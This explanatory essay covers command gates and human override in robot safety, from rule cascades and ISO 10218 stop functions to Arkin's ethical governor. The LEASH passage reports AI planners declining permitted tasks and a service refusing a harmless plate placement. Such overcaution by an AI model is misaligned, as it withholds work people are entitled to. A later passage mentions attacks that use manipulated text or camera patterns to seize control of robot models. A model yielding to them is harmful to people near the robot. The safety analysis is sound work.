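# Command Gates and Human Override in Robot Safety

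## What a command gate is and where it sits in a robot

A command gate is a component that every command to a robot must pass through before the robot can move. The gate compares the command with one or more rules and then allows it, blocks it or, in some designs, sends a question to a person. A command can be anything from a spoken request to a speed value for a single motor. Many gates are rule cascades, which are short lists of hand-written rules that a program tries in a fixed order until one applies.

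The word "every" is an important part of the definition. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that still influences computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder named this principle complete mediation. The system must check each access to each object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A check on spoken orders does not gate a robot arm if a technician's laptop can drive the same arm through a separate cable.

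Command gates descend from the interlock, a device that keeps a machine from running until some condition holds. A mechanical interlock physically blocks a part, an electrical one cuts the circuit while a guard is open, and a software one does the same in an industrial controller's program. The fence around a factory robot commonly has an interlock on its door, and some convicted drunk drivers have one in their car, which won't start until they pass a breath test. An interlock responds to current conditions rather than the content of the command, so the same "start" command that works with the door shut is blocked when it is open. Many accident reports describe an operator who bypassed the interlock on purpose to work on the machine.

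### One order, three levels

Suppose a person at a desk tells a robot arm to bring a full cup of water, and an open laptop stands between the cup and the person. In a typical current design, a planner turns the order into steps such as "grasp the cup" and "move it to the right". A motion controller turns each step into a stream of joint positions and speeds, and the motor drives turn that stream into electric current. Google DeepMind's newest robot models follow this pattern in the upper stages. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans the task and talks to people, and another that converts camera images and language into motor control.

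A gate beside the planner has the instruction and a view of the scene, so it can take account of what the objects are. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put three gates there and tested them on a task much like this one, in which the robot had to set a cup of water on a coaster beyond a laptop. The task gate examined the instruction together with the camera images and approved it. The action gate rejected the proposed route, which carried the cup over the laptop, and the planner then found a way around. A commit gate examined the release just before the gripper opened, because a release that looked harmless when a long movement began may no longer be harmless when the arm arrives.

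One level down, commands are numbers rather than words. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists what the controller of a widely used research arm checks: the position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of each joint, and similar values for the hand. On the Franka Research 3, the hand may move at up to 3.0 metres per second and the base joint may turn at up to 2.62 radians per second (about 150 degrees per second). These limits are necessary conditions, and the controller aborts the motion if a command breaks one. If a command breaks only a recommended condition, the controller adjusts the path and continues the motion.

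Some of these limits depend on where the arm is. For the base joint, whose range ends at 2.9007 radians, the highest speed allowed towards that end from position q is

min(2.62, max(0, √(2 × 6.0 × (2.9007 − q)) − 0.6599)).

The square root is the highest speed from which a joint braking at 6.0 radians per second squared can stop by the end of its range, and the subtraction adds a margin. A tenth of a radian from the end, the limit is about 0.44 radians per second, a sixth of the normal maximum. The rule covers only the arm, so it allows the arm to carry a full cup over the laptop at walking pace. Zhu and colleagues make the same criticism of collision checks, which will pass a route that ends with a phone in a bowl of water.

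By the time a command reaches the motor drive, it consists only of electrical and mechanical quantities. When a program commands the Franka arm's joint torques (turning forces) directly, the only necessary condition listed for that mode is that no torque changes faster than 1,000 newton-metres per second. At its boundary with the vehicle, Autoware, open-source software for driverless vehicles, cuts any value beyond the physical limit back to the maximum, and the vehicle makes an emergency stop if commands arrive too seldom for its current speed. Checks like these catch a faulty program or a broken cable, which a gate that reads sentences would miss. They are also fast, which matters because a hand can enter an arm's path in well under a second. Zhu and colleagues found that a general-purpose AI model took about 20 seconds for each gate decision, so they switched to smaller models that return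 only a score.

Engineers therefore use several gates in layers. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) traces how concern has widened from failing components in industrial robots to unsafe contact with people sharing their workspace, and then to unsafe decisions in unmapped places. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software framework for robots run by AI planners, the robot's own built-in limits form the innermost and most authoritative layer. They act last, so approval from a higher layer cannot override them. But they cannot correct an upper gate's wrong judgement about water and laptops. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and warns that its models' ability to stop work when a person comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

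### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can let an unsafe command through, which is a missed hazard, or block a safe one, which is a false refusal. In LEASH, a model gives each proposed command a safety score between 0 and 1, and the gate allows the command only if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces missed hazards but increases false refusals.

Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the planner and counted harm or near-harm, such as a knife carried over a hand, in 11.23% of 276 simulated runs without LEASH and in none with it. The share of runs that ended safely and successfully rose slightly, from 78.99% to 80.80%. The gates don't account for all of this improvement, because LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy. Of the tasks that were harmful from the outset, the task gate blocked about half and the planner refused the rest. On a physical arm,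 harm fell from two runs in 13 to none, but 13 runs without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of around one in five.

With LEASH, four of the five planners tested on the physical arm each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. All four failed the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing a person a small knife. They mostly declined these tasks or never properly began them, although two of these models had readily attempted similar tasks in the same research group's simulations. A separate commercial service, the Dream API, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but finished only 28.2% of them safely. In one run, after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy, it did not carry out a harmless instruction to place a plate.

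Let p be the probability that a command is unsafe. Refusing is the better choice when p times the harm of a missed hazard exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false refusal. If a missed hazard is 99 times as harmful, the gate should refuse any command with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. *CATWAY* (2026), which applies this kind of reasoning to robot commands, cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. That preference is a reason to set the harm of a false refusal above zero, but it hardly settles how high to set it when the command involves a knife.

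### When the order of the rules matters

In some cascades, each rule can only veto the command or have no effect, and the command goes through if no rule vetoes it. The order of the rules cannot change the verdict, because one veto is enough, but it does change how long the decision takes and which reason the robot reports, which is that of the first veto. A sensible designer puts a quick speed check before a slow examination of the camera image.

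Things are different once rules can return different verdicts. Take a cascade of three:

- **Liquid rule:** refuse if the route carries an open, full cup over electronics.
- **Heat rule:** ask if the robot cannot tell how hot the contents are.
- **Owner rule:** allow if the order comes from the robot's owner.

The owner says "bring the cup". The cup is open and full of water, the laptop lies on the only route, and the temperature sensor gives no reading, so all three rules apply. If the program checks them in the order liquid, heat, owner, it stops at the liquid rule and refuses. If the order is owner, heat, liquid, it stops at the owner rule and the robot carries the water over the laptop. An engineer who reviewed each rule separately would find no difference between the two lists.

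Computer security has dealt with this problem for decades in access control, which governs who may read or change which data. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes "first-applicable", the method of most firewalls, from "deny-overrides", in which any refusal wins regardless of its position. A robot gate with three verdicts could extend the second method by ranking refuse above ask and ask above allow. The liquid rule would then prevail in either order. However, exceptions would be awkward to write, because a rule allowing a trained nurse to do what the gate refuses to everyone else could never override the refusal.

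Rules can also fail to give an answer, for instance because something covers the camera. In XACML, a standard language for access rules, a first-applicable list returns "indeterminate" as soon as one rule fails like this. Li and colleagues consider this too coarse, because if the failed rule could only have allowed the request and the next rule allows it, the answer is "allow" whatever the failed rule would have returned.

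### When no rule applies

Every cascade also needs a default, the verdict it gives when no rule matches. Suppose a visitor asks for a cup of cold drain cleaner. There are no electronics on the route, the robot has a temperature reading and the visitor is not the owner, so none of the three rules applies. The robot delivers the drain cleaner under default-allow and stays where it is under default-refuse, but default-refuse also stops it from bringing the same visitor cold water.

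Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default-refuse because its mistakes are easier to find. If the designers forget to permit something harmless, a user soon complains, whereas if they forget to forbid something harmful, the system works normally and the gap may go unnoticed until the harm occurs. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built as a refuse, ask or allow cascade. It makes a related point about robots, that a check on constraints catches only what the engineer thought to check.

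However, default-refuse applies only when no rule matches, so one broad permission is enough to defeat it. If the owner asks for the drain cleaner, the owner rule matches and the gate allows the order. The argument for default-refuse also comes from computers, where refusing access to a file leaves the file unchanged. A robot arm at rest can usually stay at rest, but a drone in the air or a car in a traffic lane has no equally safe way to do nothing.

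### Overrides, fallbacks and five questions

People can override the gate in two ways. In a negative override, a human forbids or stops an action the gate would allow, as when the person at the desk calls out while the arm is moving. The emergency stop button is the most familiar form. In a positive override, a human orders the robot to do something the gate has refused. A person might do this because the laptop is broken and on its way to be recycled. A mistaken negative override usually wastes some time, whereas a mistaken positive one removes the gate's protection when the gate has detected a hazard.

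A fallback is the simpler program or person that takes control when the normal controller or its gate cannot decide. Parada reports that Google DeepMind now tests whether its planning model requests human intervention when it is uncertain. This approach makes a person the fallback and assumes that one is available.

These terms make it possible to put the same five questions to very different machines:

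1. What does the gate check?
2. When does it check?
3. Who wrote the rule?
4. What happens when the check fails?
5. Who can overrule the result?

Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* is a working example of a command gate. It receives commands from the driving planner, a remote operator and an emergency handler, and forwards one of them to the vehicle. Immediately before the command leaves the software, the gate checks its speed, acceleration, jerk and steering against numerical limits that each vehicle's engineers can set. When a command exceeds a limit, the gate reduces it to the permitted range and publishes a notice. The developers treat frequent notices as a sign that something upstream needs attention. A remote operator can take the planner's place, but the documentation describes the limits as covering all control commands, which would include the operator's.

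## Factory robots: interlocks, stop buttons and the hand-held enabling switch

The gate for a factory robot is simpler than the one in Autoware's vehicles because most of the time it only has to check that nobody is near. A robot arm that welds car bodies typically stands in a cell, a fenced area with an interlocked door, and runs its program at full speed until someone opens that door. Safety is more complicated when a person has to go inside while the motors are live, for example to teach the arm a new path or find out why it keeps dropping parts.

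The rules for such cells come mainly from ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The current edition (ISO, 2025) applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. An ISO committee wrote it, and robot makers, employers, trade unions and safety bodies could take part. The committee left many values for the integrator (the company that builds the cell) to set after a risk assessment. The employer must then keep the cell in that condition.

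The US version of the new edition appeared on 29 October 2025, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The European Commission listed both parts in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A company that follows them can now presume that its machine meets the EU safety requirements they cover, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

### Three modes and a fence

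A selector on the robot determines which protections apply. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a selector that locks in each position, for instance with a removable key, although access codes can replace the selector. The standard sets separate requirements for automatic operation, manual operation at reduced speed and manual operation at high speed. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains in its guide to the previous edition that every safeguard must be closed or working in automatic mode. In the manual modes, the safeguards may be open, and other protections replace them.

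The door switch is the most familiar safeguard, but a light curtain, a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat can do the same job. These devices detect people but don't physically block them, so they must be far enough from the robot for it to stop before anyone reaches it. If an arm takes half a second to stop and a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 0.8 metres before the arm is still. If a light curtain were any closer than that, the person could reach the arm while it was still moving. A heavier load or worn brakes can lengthen the stop after the cell is installed. This is a good reason to recheck stopping performance and safety distances while the cell is in use, as *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, recommends.

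In some cells without a fence, sensors slow the robot as a person approaches and stop it before contact is possible. In others, the robot may touch people, and the integrator limits its force and pressure so that contact doesn't injure them. Part 2 now contains limits for this contact, which distinguish between a body part that the robot merely pushes and one that it clamps against something. ISO avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" because, in its view, only a complete application can be shown to be suitable for sharing space with people. Even a weak robot can be dangerous if, for example, it holds a blade. OSHA warns that robots that can lift only 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications.

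### Protective stops, emergency stops and safe torque off

When the door opens, a safeguard triggers a protective stop of the cell without any human decision. An emergency stop, the negative override, needs a person to press a button. DGUV's guide calls for a clearly visible button at every place of operation and another on the teach pendant, the portable control unit a programmer uses to move the arm. The buttons have to be red on a yellow background. An unplugged pendant is a hazard because its button looks the same but does nothing, so workers have to store it where nobody will reach for it by mistake.

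Stopping a heavy arm is harder than it sounds. Engineers distinguish three stop categories:

- **Category 0:** the control system cuts power to the motors at once, and mechanical brakes bring the arm to rest.
- **Category 1:** the motors brake the arm under control, and the power goes off when it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** the motors brake the arm and stay powered while it stands still.

Category 0 depends on the fewest components, but repeated hard braking wears out the brakes, which eventually makes the robot less safe. Category 1 is gentler on the machine, but the drive electronics that slow the arm are normally not built to safety standards and might fail just as someone opens the door. The arm could then coast or even accelerate, so a safety timer cuts the power after a set interval, whatever the electronics are doing. Newer controllers also compare the arm's actual slowdown with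 the expected one, so they can detect the fault before the timer runs out. Category 2 is acceptable for a protective stop only if a separate safety function keeps checking that the arm is at rest.

The usual way to remove the power is safe torque off, a function of the motor drive that blocks the energy a motor needs to produce a turning force. The robot's program may keep sending commands, but they cannot drive the motor. This comes close to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation, because commands from the program, the pendant or a technician's laptop all have to pass through the same drive. But without torque, only the brakes keep gravity from pulling the arm down. The drive may also still be connected to the electricity supply, so an electrician has to isolate it before touching the wiring.

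Each of these functions has to work when it is needed, and the standard expresses how reliably as a performance level (PL), on a scale from a (lowest) to e. The previous edition demanded PL d almost across the board. The new Part 2 lists a default for each function, which the designer can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions, whose article is by a member of the standards committees, gives these examples:

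| Safety function | Trigger | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses the button | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c |
| Protective stop | A safeguard detects a person or an open door | The hazardous functions linked to that safeguard cease | PL d |
| Enabling function | The hand-held switch leaves its middle position | Protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | The robot is in a mode that requires it | Speed stays at or below the set limit, at most 250 mm/s | PL d |

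The red stop button has the lowest requirement in the table, probably because it only helps if somebody notices the danger and reaches it in time, so designers treat it as an addition to the safeguards and don't rely on it to keep people safe.

Until now, a PL d safety function has usually had two channels. In Universal Robots' description of its own arms, two independent safety channels monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable the function. In the interview *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (KEBA, 2024), two of the automation company's engineers explained that under the draft standard, a design would no longer need this structure if its probability of a dangerous failure stayed below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is one failure in about 2.3 million hours, or some 260 years of continuous running. At that rate, a company running a thousand such robots day and night could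 still expect almost four failures of the function a year. Most would injure nobody, because a failed door switch, for example, matters only if someone opens the door before the fault is found.

### A reset is not a start

After an emergency stop, somebody has to release the button before work can resume. DGUV's guide states that releasing it must not set the robot moving. A person also has to operate a separate start control. The 2025 edition covers this in its own clause on restart interlocks and resets, with an annex on how to build them.

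One accident in OSHA's manual shows why. A service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to continue, and the arm struck him. In this control system, the end of a "stop" condition was enough to restart the arm, although nobody had ordered it to move and the worker who had ended the condition was standing in its path.

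In another OSHA case, a worker accidentally switched on the power while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. Two rules address this. Switching on the power must not by itself cause movement, and for most servicing the worker must shut off the energy supply and lock it, a procedure called lockout/tagout. The worker puts a personal padlock on the switch, so the person most at risk controls whether the machine can start again. Robots also need a single point of control, so nobody can start the arm from another panel while a programmer is using the pendant.

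OSHA does allow automatic restarts in shared workspaces if sensors continuously confirm that nobody is inside. The exception is reasonable, but it requires much more capable sensing than a door switch, which only registers that someone has opened the door. To restart safely without a human decision, the system has to detect anyone still inside, including someone crouching behind the workpiece.

### The switch that stops when you let go or clench

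When the programmer goes inside, the open door would normally keep the arm still. The enabling switch, usually a spring-loaded grip or button on the pendant with three positions, lets it move. The robot can move while the programmer holds the switch halfway down, and it stops if the programmer releases the switch or squeezes it all the way.

The switch has a third position because frightened people don't reliably let go. A note from an older US robot standard, reproduced in *Operation of enabling switches*, refers to tests in which people reacted to an emergency either by releasing an object or by gripping it tighter. With a two-position switch, gripping tighter would keep the robot running. DGUV's guide permits two-position switches only on old equipment. According to the guide, they are more comfortable over a long session because the user doesn't have to hold the grip at a precise pressure,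 but DGUV prefers three positions wherever space is tight.

The switch must also keep the robot stopped after a frightened programmer clenches it. As the hand relaxes, the switch passes back through the middle position, and this must not re-enable the robot. The programmer has to release the switch completely and press it again. On robots from Epson (2025), the arm comes to a controlled stop whenever the switch leaves the middle position, and safe torque off then activates.

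Pressing the switch halfway is supposed to permit movement without causing it. To move the arm, the programmer must also hold down a direction key, and the arm stops when either hand lets go. According to DGUV's guide, the direction keys do not have to meet the same safety requirements as the enabling switch, so a faulty key might already be "on" when the programmer presses the switch, and the arm would start at once. The guide's remedy is to tell people about this in training, which is rather weak protection compared with the engineering elsewhere in the cell.

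Leaving the high-speed mode aside for a moment, the logic of the whole cell fits on one line:

motors powered = no emergency stop AND [(automatic AND guard closed) OR (manual AND switch in middle position)]

In either mode, the emergency stop keeps the motors off even if the other conditions are met. The motors also stay off by default if no branch is satisfied, and they turn off if the gate itself fails. In the wiring and programming example in *Three-position enabling switch*, from a manual for a safety controller, the outputs that power the robot switch off as soon as the controller finds an error in its own checks, and they stay off until someone resets it. In the same example, the robot has power when the hand-held switch is in its middle position, whether or not the guard is open.

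The enabling switch is therefore a positive override with restrictions. The programmer must first put the robot into manual mode, which takes a key or a code. The arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and this permission ends as soon as the programmer's grip relaxes or tightens. It applies only to the person holding the switch. If a colleague must also be inside, DGUV's guide requires additional protection, such as a second enabling switch, so that either person can stop the arm.

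The speed limit gives the programmer time to react. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres in half a second. The research arm described earlier, at its top hand speed of 3 metres per second, would travel 1.5 metres in the same time. According to DGUV's guide, a bump is generally the only hazard at reduced speed, but the limit should be lower still where the arm could crush someone against a fixture. DGUV's limit applies at the plate where the tool is attached, whereas OSHA's applies to any part of the installation. The difference matters with a long tool, because its tip moves much faster than the plate when the wrist turns.

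Under the previous edition, a designer could set the lower speed without having a safety function monitor it, and rely on the enabling switch alone. The new edition requires a safety function to monitor the speed in this mode for all but the weakest robots. KEBA's engineers highlighted this change as an improvement. If a programming error makes the arm move too fast, the safety function now enforces the limit without relying on the programmer to react in time.

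Some faults appear only at working speed, so a technician may need to watch the arm run fast with the guard open. DGUV's guide allows this as an exception, in high-speed manual mode, if the technician holds the enabling switch and presses a separate button to select the higher speed. The selection expires if nobody uses the enabling switch for more than five minutes. The technician also needs a protected place to stand, with at least half a metre between the fence and the robot's reach. That position has to provide the protection that low speed otherwise would, and the technician may well react too slowly with the switch to prevent an impact.

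### Why people defeat safeguards

These safeguards protect workers only while they remain in place. DGUV's guide treats defeating them as foreseeable misuse, which designers have to consider from the outset. In its example, unplugging a teach pendant breaks the emergency-stop circuit and halts the whole line, so factories that move pendants between robots need a temporary bypass. The guide warns that the bypass button may stick, or that workers may deliberately lock it in place for convenience, and recommends a timer that ends the bypass after a few minutes.

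People defeat safeguards out of haste as well as for convenience. OSHA describes employers, and sometimes workers, pressing to restart production, which leads people to skip steps or overlook a colleague's position. Among workers' own errors, it calls over-familiarity the most common problem, with people who know a machine well stepping into dangerous positions while programming or repairing it. Studies in Sweden and Japan, which OSHA cites without giving figures, found that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and maintenance rather than in normal operation. During this work, people have to be inside the fence, often with some of its protections suspended. However, a count of accidents by phase cannot separate the effect of a defeated safeguard from the effect of standing closer to the arm.

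Each unnecessary stop is a false refusal, and the workers it inconveniences can often prevent the next one by bypassing the safeguard. Designers can make bypassing less tempting. The 2025 edition adds a "normal stop", for example for the end of a shift, which brings the machine to rest without dropping its load. According to IBF Solutions, one aim is to discourage people from using the emergency stop for this purpose. A restart that needs no walk back to the control desk would also help, as would a slow mode in which a technician is allowed to clear a jam.

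Employers can also check whether anyone has changed a robot's safety functions. Many of these functions are now software settings, so a change such as a raised speed limit isn't visible on the machine. OSHA suggests recording a checksum, a short number calculated from all the safety settings, and comparing it at each inspection. If the number differs, a setting has changed. The checksum doesn't detect a taped-over door switch, so an inspector still has to open the door and see whether the robot stops.

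### Robots that fall when the power goes

Every stop described so far ends with an arm that is bolted to the floor and held by its brakes. A two-legged robot has no such resting state, because it stays upright only while its motors keep making small corrections, and safe torque off would stop them. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable by themselves.

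A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor would release about 500 joules if it collapsed, while a 100-kilogram arm moving at the permitted 250 millimetres per second carries about 3 joules. Limiting the humanoid's walking speed would barely reduce this energy, because most of it comes from the robot's height. The humanoid could probably fall on anyone close enough to press a button on its back.

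A humanoid could use a version of the category 1 stop in which it kneels or sits down before losing power. This requires a working balance controller, and a fault in that controller may be the reason for the stop. In a fixed arm, the safety timer handles such a fault by cutting the power regardless, but in a humanoid this would cause a fall. The robot could instead hand control to a simpler, more trustworthy balance program, similar to the arrangement in some aircraft, but that program would also need working motors and sensors.

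ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance. According to the proposal, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work on the new standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which requirements can still change considerably. A parallel European project, DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, started in January 2026.

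The finished standard will still leave large gaps. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public, so it will not cover humanoids in homes or shops. It will also exclude humanoids whose movements a remote operator entirely controls. Rules for integrating these robots into a workplace will come in a separate second part.

Manufacturers are helping to draft the text, and Novanta describes them debating it with safety engineers in meetings that last several days. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that, in the meantime, companies that deploy two-legged robots have to bear the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves. The cautious course is to keep the fence and move it outwards. A rigid robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone 1.7 metres away when it falls, and further if its arms are raised, so people have to be kept out of the whole area where it could land.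 That gives up much of the benefit of a machine designed to work in spaces built for people.

### Learned controllers behind old gates

The fence and the enabling switch work the same way whether an engineer programmed the robot's movements or a neural network generates them. Manufacturers increasingly want robots controlled by foundation models, which are large models trained on varied data so that one system can handle many tasks and robots. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) examined whether such models are ready for factories in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*. Two of the three work at Siemens, which makes factory control systems.

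They drew eleven general demands, such as safety, real-time performance and trust, from 125 publications on industrial robotics, and broke these down into 149 yes-or-no criteria. Authorisation, supervision, compliance and safeguards were among the aspects they considered for every demand. A language model, GPT-5.1, checked the papers describing 324 robot models against each criterion separately, making 48,276 decisions in total. Even the best robot models met only a fraction of the criteria, and their strengths tended to be limited to a few areas.

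These scores are deliberately strict. The language model had to mark a feature as missing if a paper did not clearly document it, and there is little reason for a research paper about grasping objects to describe who may override a stop. Some criteria also concern the surrounding equipment rather than the model being scored. The scores are therefore better evidence that developers have not yet documented a complete industrial system than that every missing function is technically infeasible. Kube and colleagues compared the automated judgements with those of experts on only a small subset.

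Besides the scores, Kube and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers used manipulated text, or a printed pattern placed in the camera's view, to severely degrade a robot model's performance or even take full control of it. A safety rule inside the same model could also fail in such an attack. They therefore call for "decoupled safety gating", meaning checks that run separately from the model, and for models that signal low confidence so that the robot can halt, ask for clarification or alert a supervisor.

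A door switch wired to safe torque off already meets the first requirement, because a pattern shown to a camera cannot make the switch register an open door as shut. But the switch cannot detect when the arm is about to weld the wrong part or, in a cell without a fence, hand someone a blade sharp end first. To prevent those errors, the gate needs rules about the content of the command.

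## The ethical governor: ordered prohibitions with a human override

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a gate with rules of this kind for military robots, though they ran it only in simulation. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) called it an ethical governor. Whenever the robot's controller generated a command to use lethal force, the governor checked it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders about when its forces may fire. If the command failed any check, the governor blocked it from reaching the actuators.

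The name comes from the steam-engine governor, a mechanical device that keeps an engine within safe bounds. The software version is a "bolt-on" component at the end of the chain, so engineers could attach it to a robot whose other programs contain no legal rules. When it blocks a proposed action, it substitutes no action, sends the reason to the planning software so that the planner can look for an alternative, and informs the human operator.

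The US Army Research Office funded the project with $300,000 over three years. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this was far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants, and that the amount might reflect how enthusiastic the department was about the subject.

### What a rule contains

Each rule in the governor is a record with seven fields. The right-hand column gives the group's example, a rule that protects cultural property.

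| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for people to read | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in words | No attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings |
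| Classification | A group, such as proportionality, used to put rules in order | None given |
| Logical form | The condition that the program tests | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

The two descriptions have no effect on the verdict. They are there so that an operator can find out why the governor refused.

The governor keeps its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply on every mission and can be changed only with "two-key" permission from two authorised people. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. All the obligations, which are the robot's only grounds for firing, come from the rules of engagement. The two-key rule therefore protects the limits on force better than the grounds for using it, because a carelessly broad obligation would widen the range of targets without anyone changing long-term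 memory.

In a companion paper, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) assigned responsibility for such mistakes both to whoever writes the rules of engagement and to whoever translates them into logic. They noted that badly worded or communicated rules had already contributed to unnecessary deaths among human soldiers and to violations of the laws of war.

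### From authorisation to proportionality

The governor works through its checks in a fixed order, and it recomputes the evidence each time the controller proposes an action.

1. **Preconditions.** Somebody has authorised lethal force, there is a military necessity, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. **Identification.** The perception software assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. The certainty must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
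3. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must be false.
4. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must be true. One example from the simulations is "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
5. **Proportionality.** The robot must have an option whose expected harm to civilians and buildings is acceptable, given the military importance of the target.

In symbols, the robot may fire only if

A ∧ N ∧ R ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P,

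where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A, N and R are the three preconditions, λ is the certainty and τ its threshold, the Fs are prohibitions, the Os are obligations, and P is true if an acceptable option exists. If nobody has loaded any obligations, the bracket of Os is false and the robot cannot fire at anything, so the default is refusal. Arkin and his co-authors chose this deliberately. In their view, it is not enough that the law permits an attack, because a mission order must also require it.

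The order of the checks affects what the robot does when it doesn't fire, but not whether it fires, because every condition has to hold. If the governor refuses because a known target has surrendered or is wounded, it reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. If any other prohibition applies, the robot reports the problem and plans again. If no obligation applies, it continues its mission. If the governor checked obligations before prohibitions, it would not notify friendly forces about a wounded soldier whom no mission order covered.

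The governor refuses to fire when it has no reason to, but this default does not protect against missing information about prohibitions. A prohibition becomes true only when the perception software or the mission data supply the matching facts. If a shrine is missing from the map and the sensors do not recognise it, the governor has no record that the target is near a cultural landmark. In ordinary two-valued logic the prohibition is then false, which counts as a pass, so the governor can permit the attack.

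To check proportionality, the program starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the position that would cause the least expected harm, discarding any position that breaks a prohibition. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if none is left, it refuses. The algorithm printed in 2009 went straight from this search to firing, although the accompanying text allowed for refusal. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, published by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner in 2012, includes the refusal branch in the algorithm.

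"Too great" depends on a five-point scale of military necessity. At level 1, the governor permits only attacks with no expected collateral damage. Level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows any amount. Arkin and colleagues stressed that these values were purely hypothetical. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview by Weng (2017), Arkin explained that a human assigns the necessity level. Whoever enters a 5 removes the limit on collateral damage, leaving only the specific prohibitions, such as those on hospitals and cultural property, to protect civilians. Better values wouldn't change this as long as the top level has no ceiling. A change to the law needs two keys, but the papers mention no such requirement for setting the necessity level.

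### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and colleagues described two demonstrations in detail, both with a simulated unmanned aircraft. They set its controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where the mission rules allowed attacks. The program treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the cultural prohibition applied and the governor blocked the attack. The scenario was loosely based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

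In the other, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. At the outset, the obligation to engage convoys applied and no prohibition did. The program rejected positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building and found one that spared both, but the attack might still have killed the people in the taxi. The governor permitted it because the necessity level allowed limited collateral damage. The group called this level "relatively low" when introducing the mission and "moderate" when describing the convoy, which suggests that the scale leaves considerable room for judgement.

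Even when it works as designed, the ethical governor can approve an attack that it expects to kill civilians. This permission follows a long tradition in the ethics of war. Under the principle of double effect, civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend can be excusable if they are proportionate to the military aim. The governor uses a stricter version from the philosopher Michael Walzer, double intention, which also requires the attacker to try to reduce those deaths.

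The demonstrations show that the program applied its rules correctly to the facts it received. In both cases, the facts that are hard to establish were supplied in advance. The aircraft had already identified the enemy with confidence, and the cemetery and the hospital were known landmarks. The weapon data were invented. The group did not report how often the governor would err with real sensors, or compare its decisions with those of soldiers in the same situations. That comparison would be needed to test Arkin's larger hypothesis that robots could eventually behave more humanely in war than people do.

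### Can the robot tell who is a target?

Arkin and colleagues called it a "major assumption" that a robot could identify targets accurately and report its own uncertainty despite the confusion of battle. Three years later, Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, but still expected machines to surpass people eventually. They cited faster processing, a wider range of sensors, and networks that would supply more data from more viewpoints than a person could take in.

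These are good reasons to expect better detection of vehicles and weapons, but weaker reasons to expect a machine to recognise that someone is surrendering, or that a man with a rifle is guarding his sheep. Those judgments often depend on what the person intends, which more cameras may not reveal.

An error at this stage also affects the later checks, which use the identification without rechecking it. If the software identifies a wedding party as enemy soldiers with enough certainty, the mission's obligation to attack such groups applies, and the proportionality check counts the guests as combatants.

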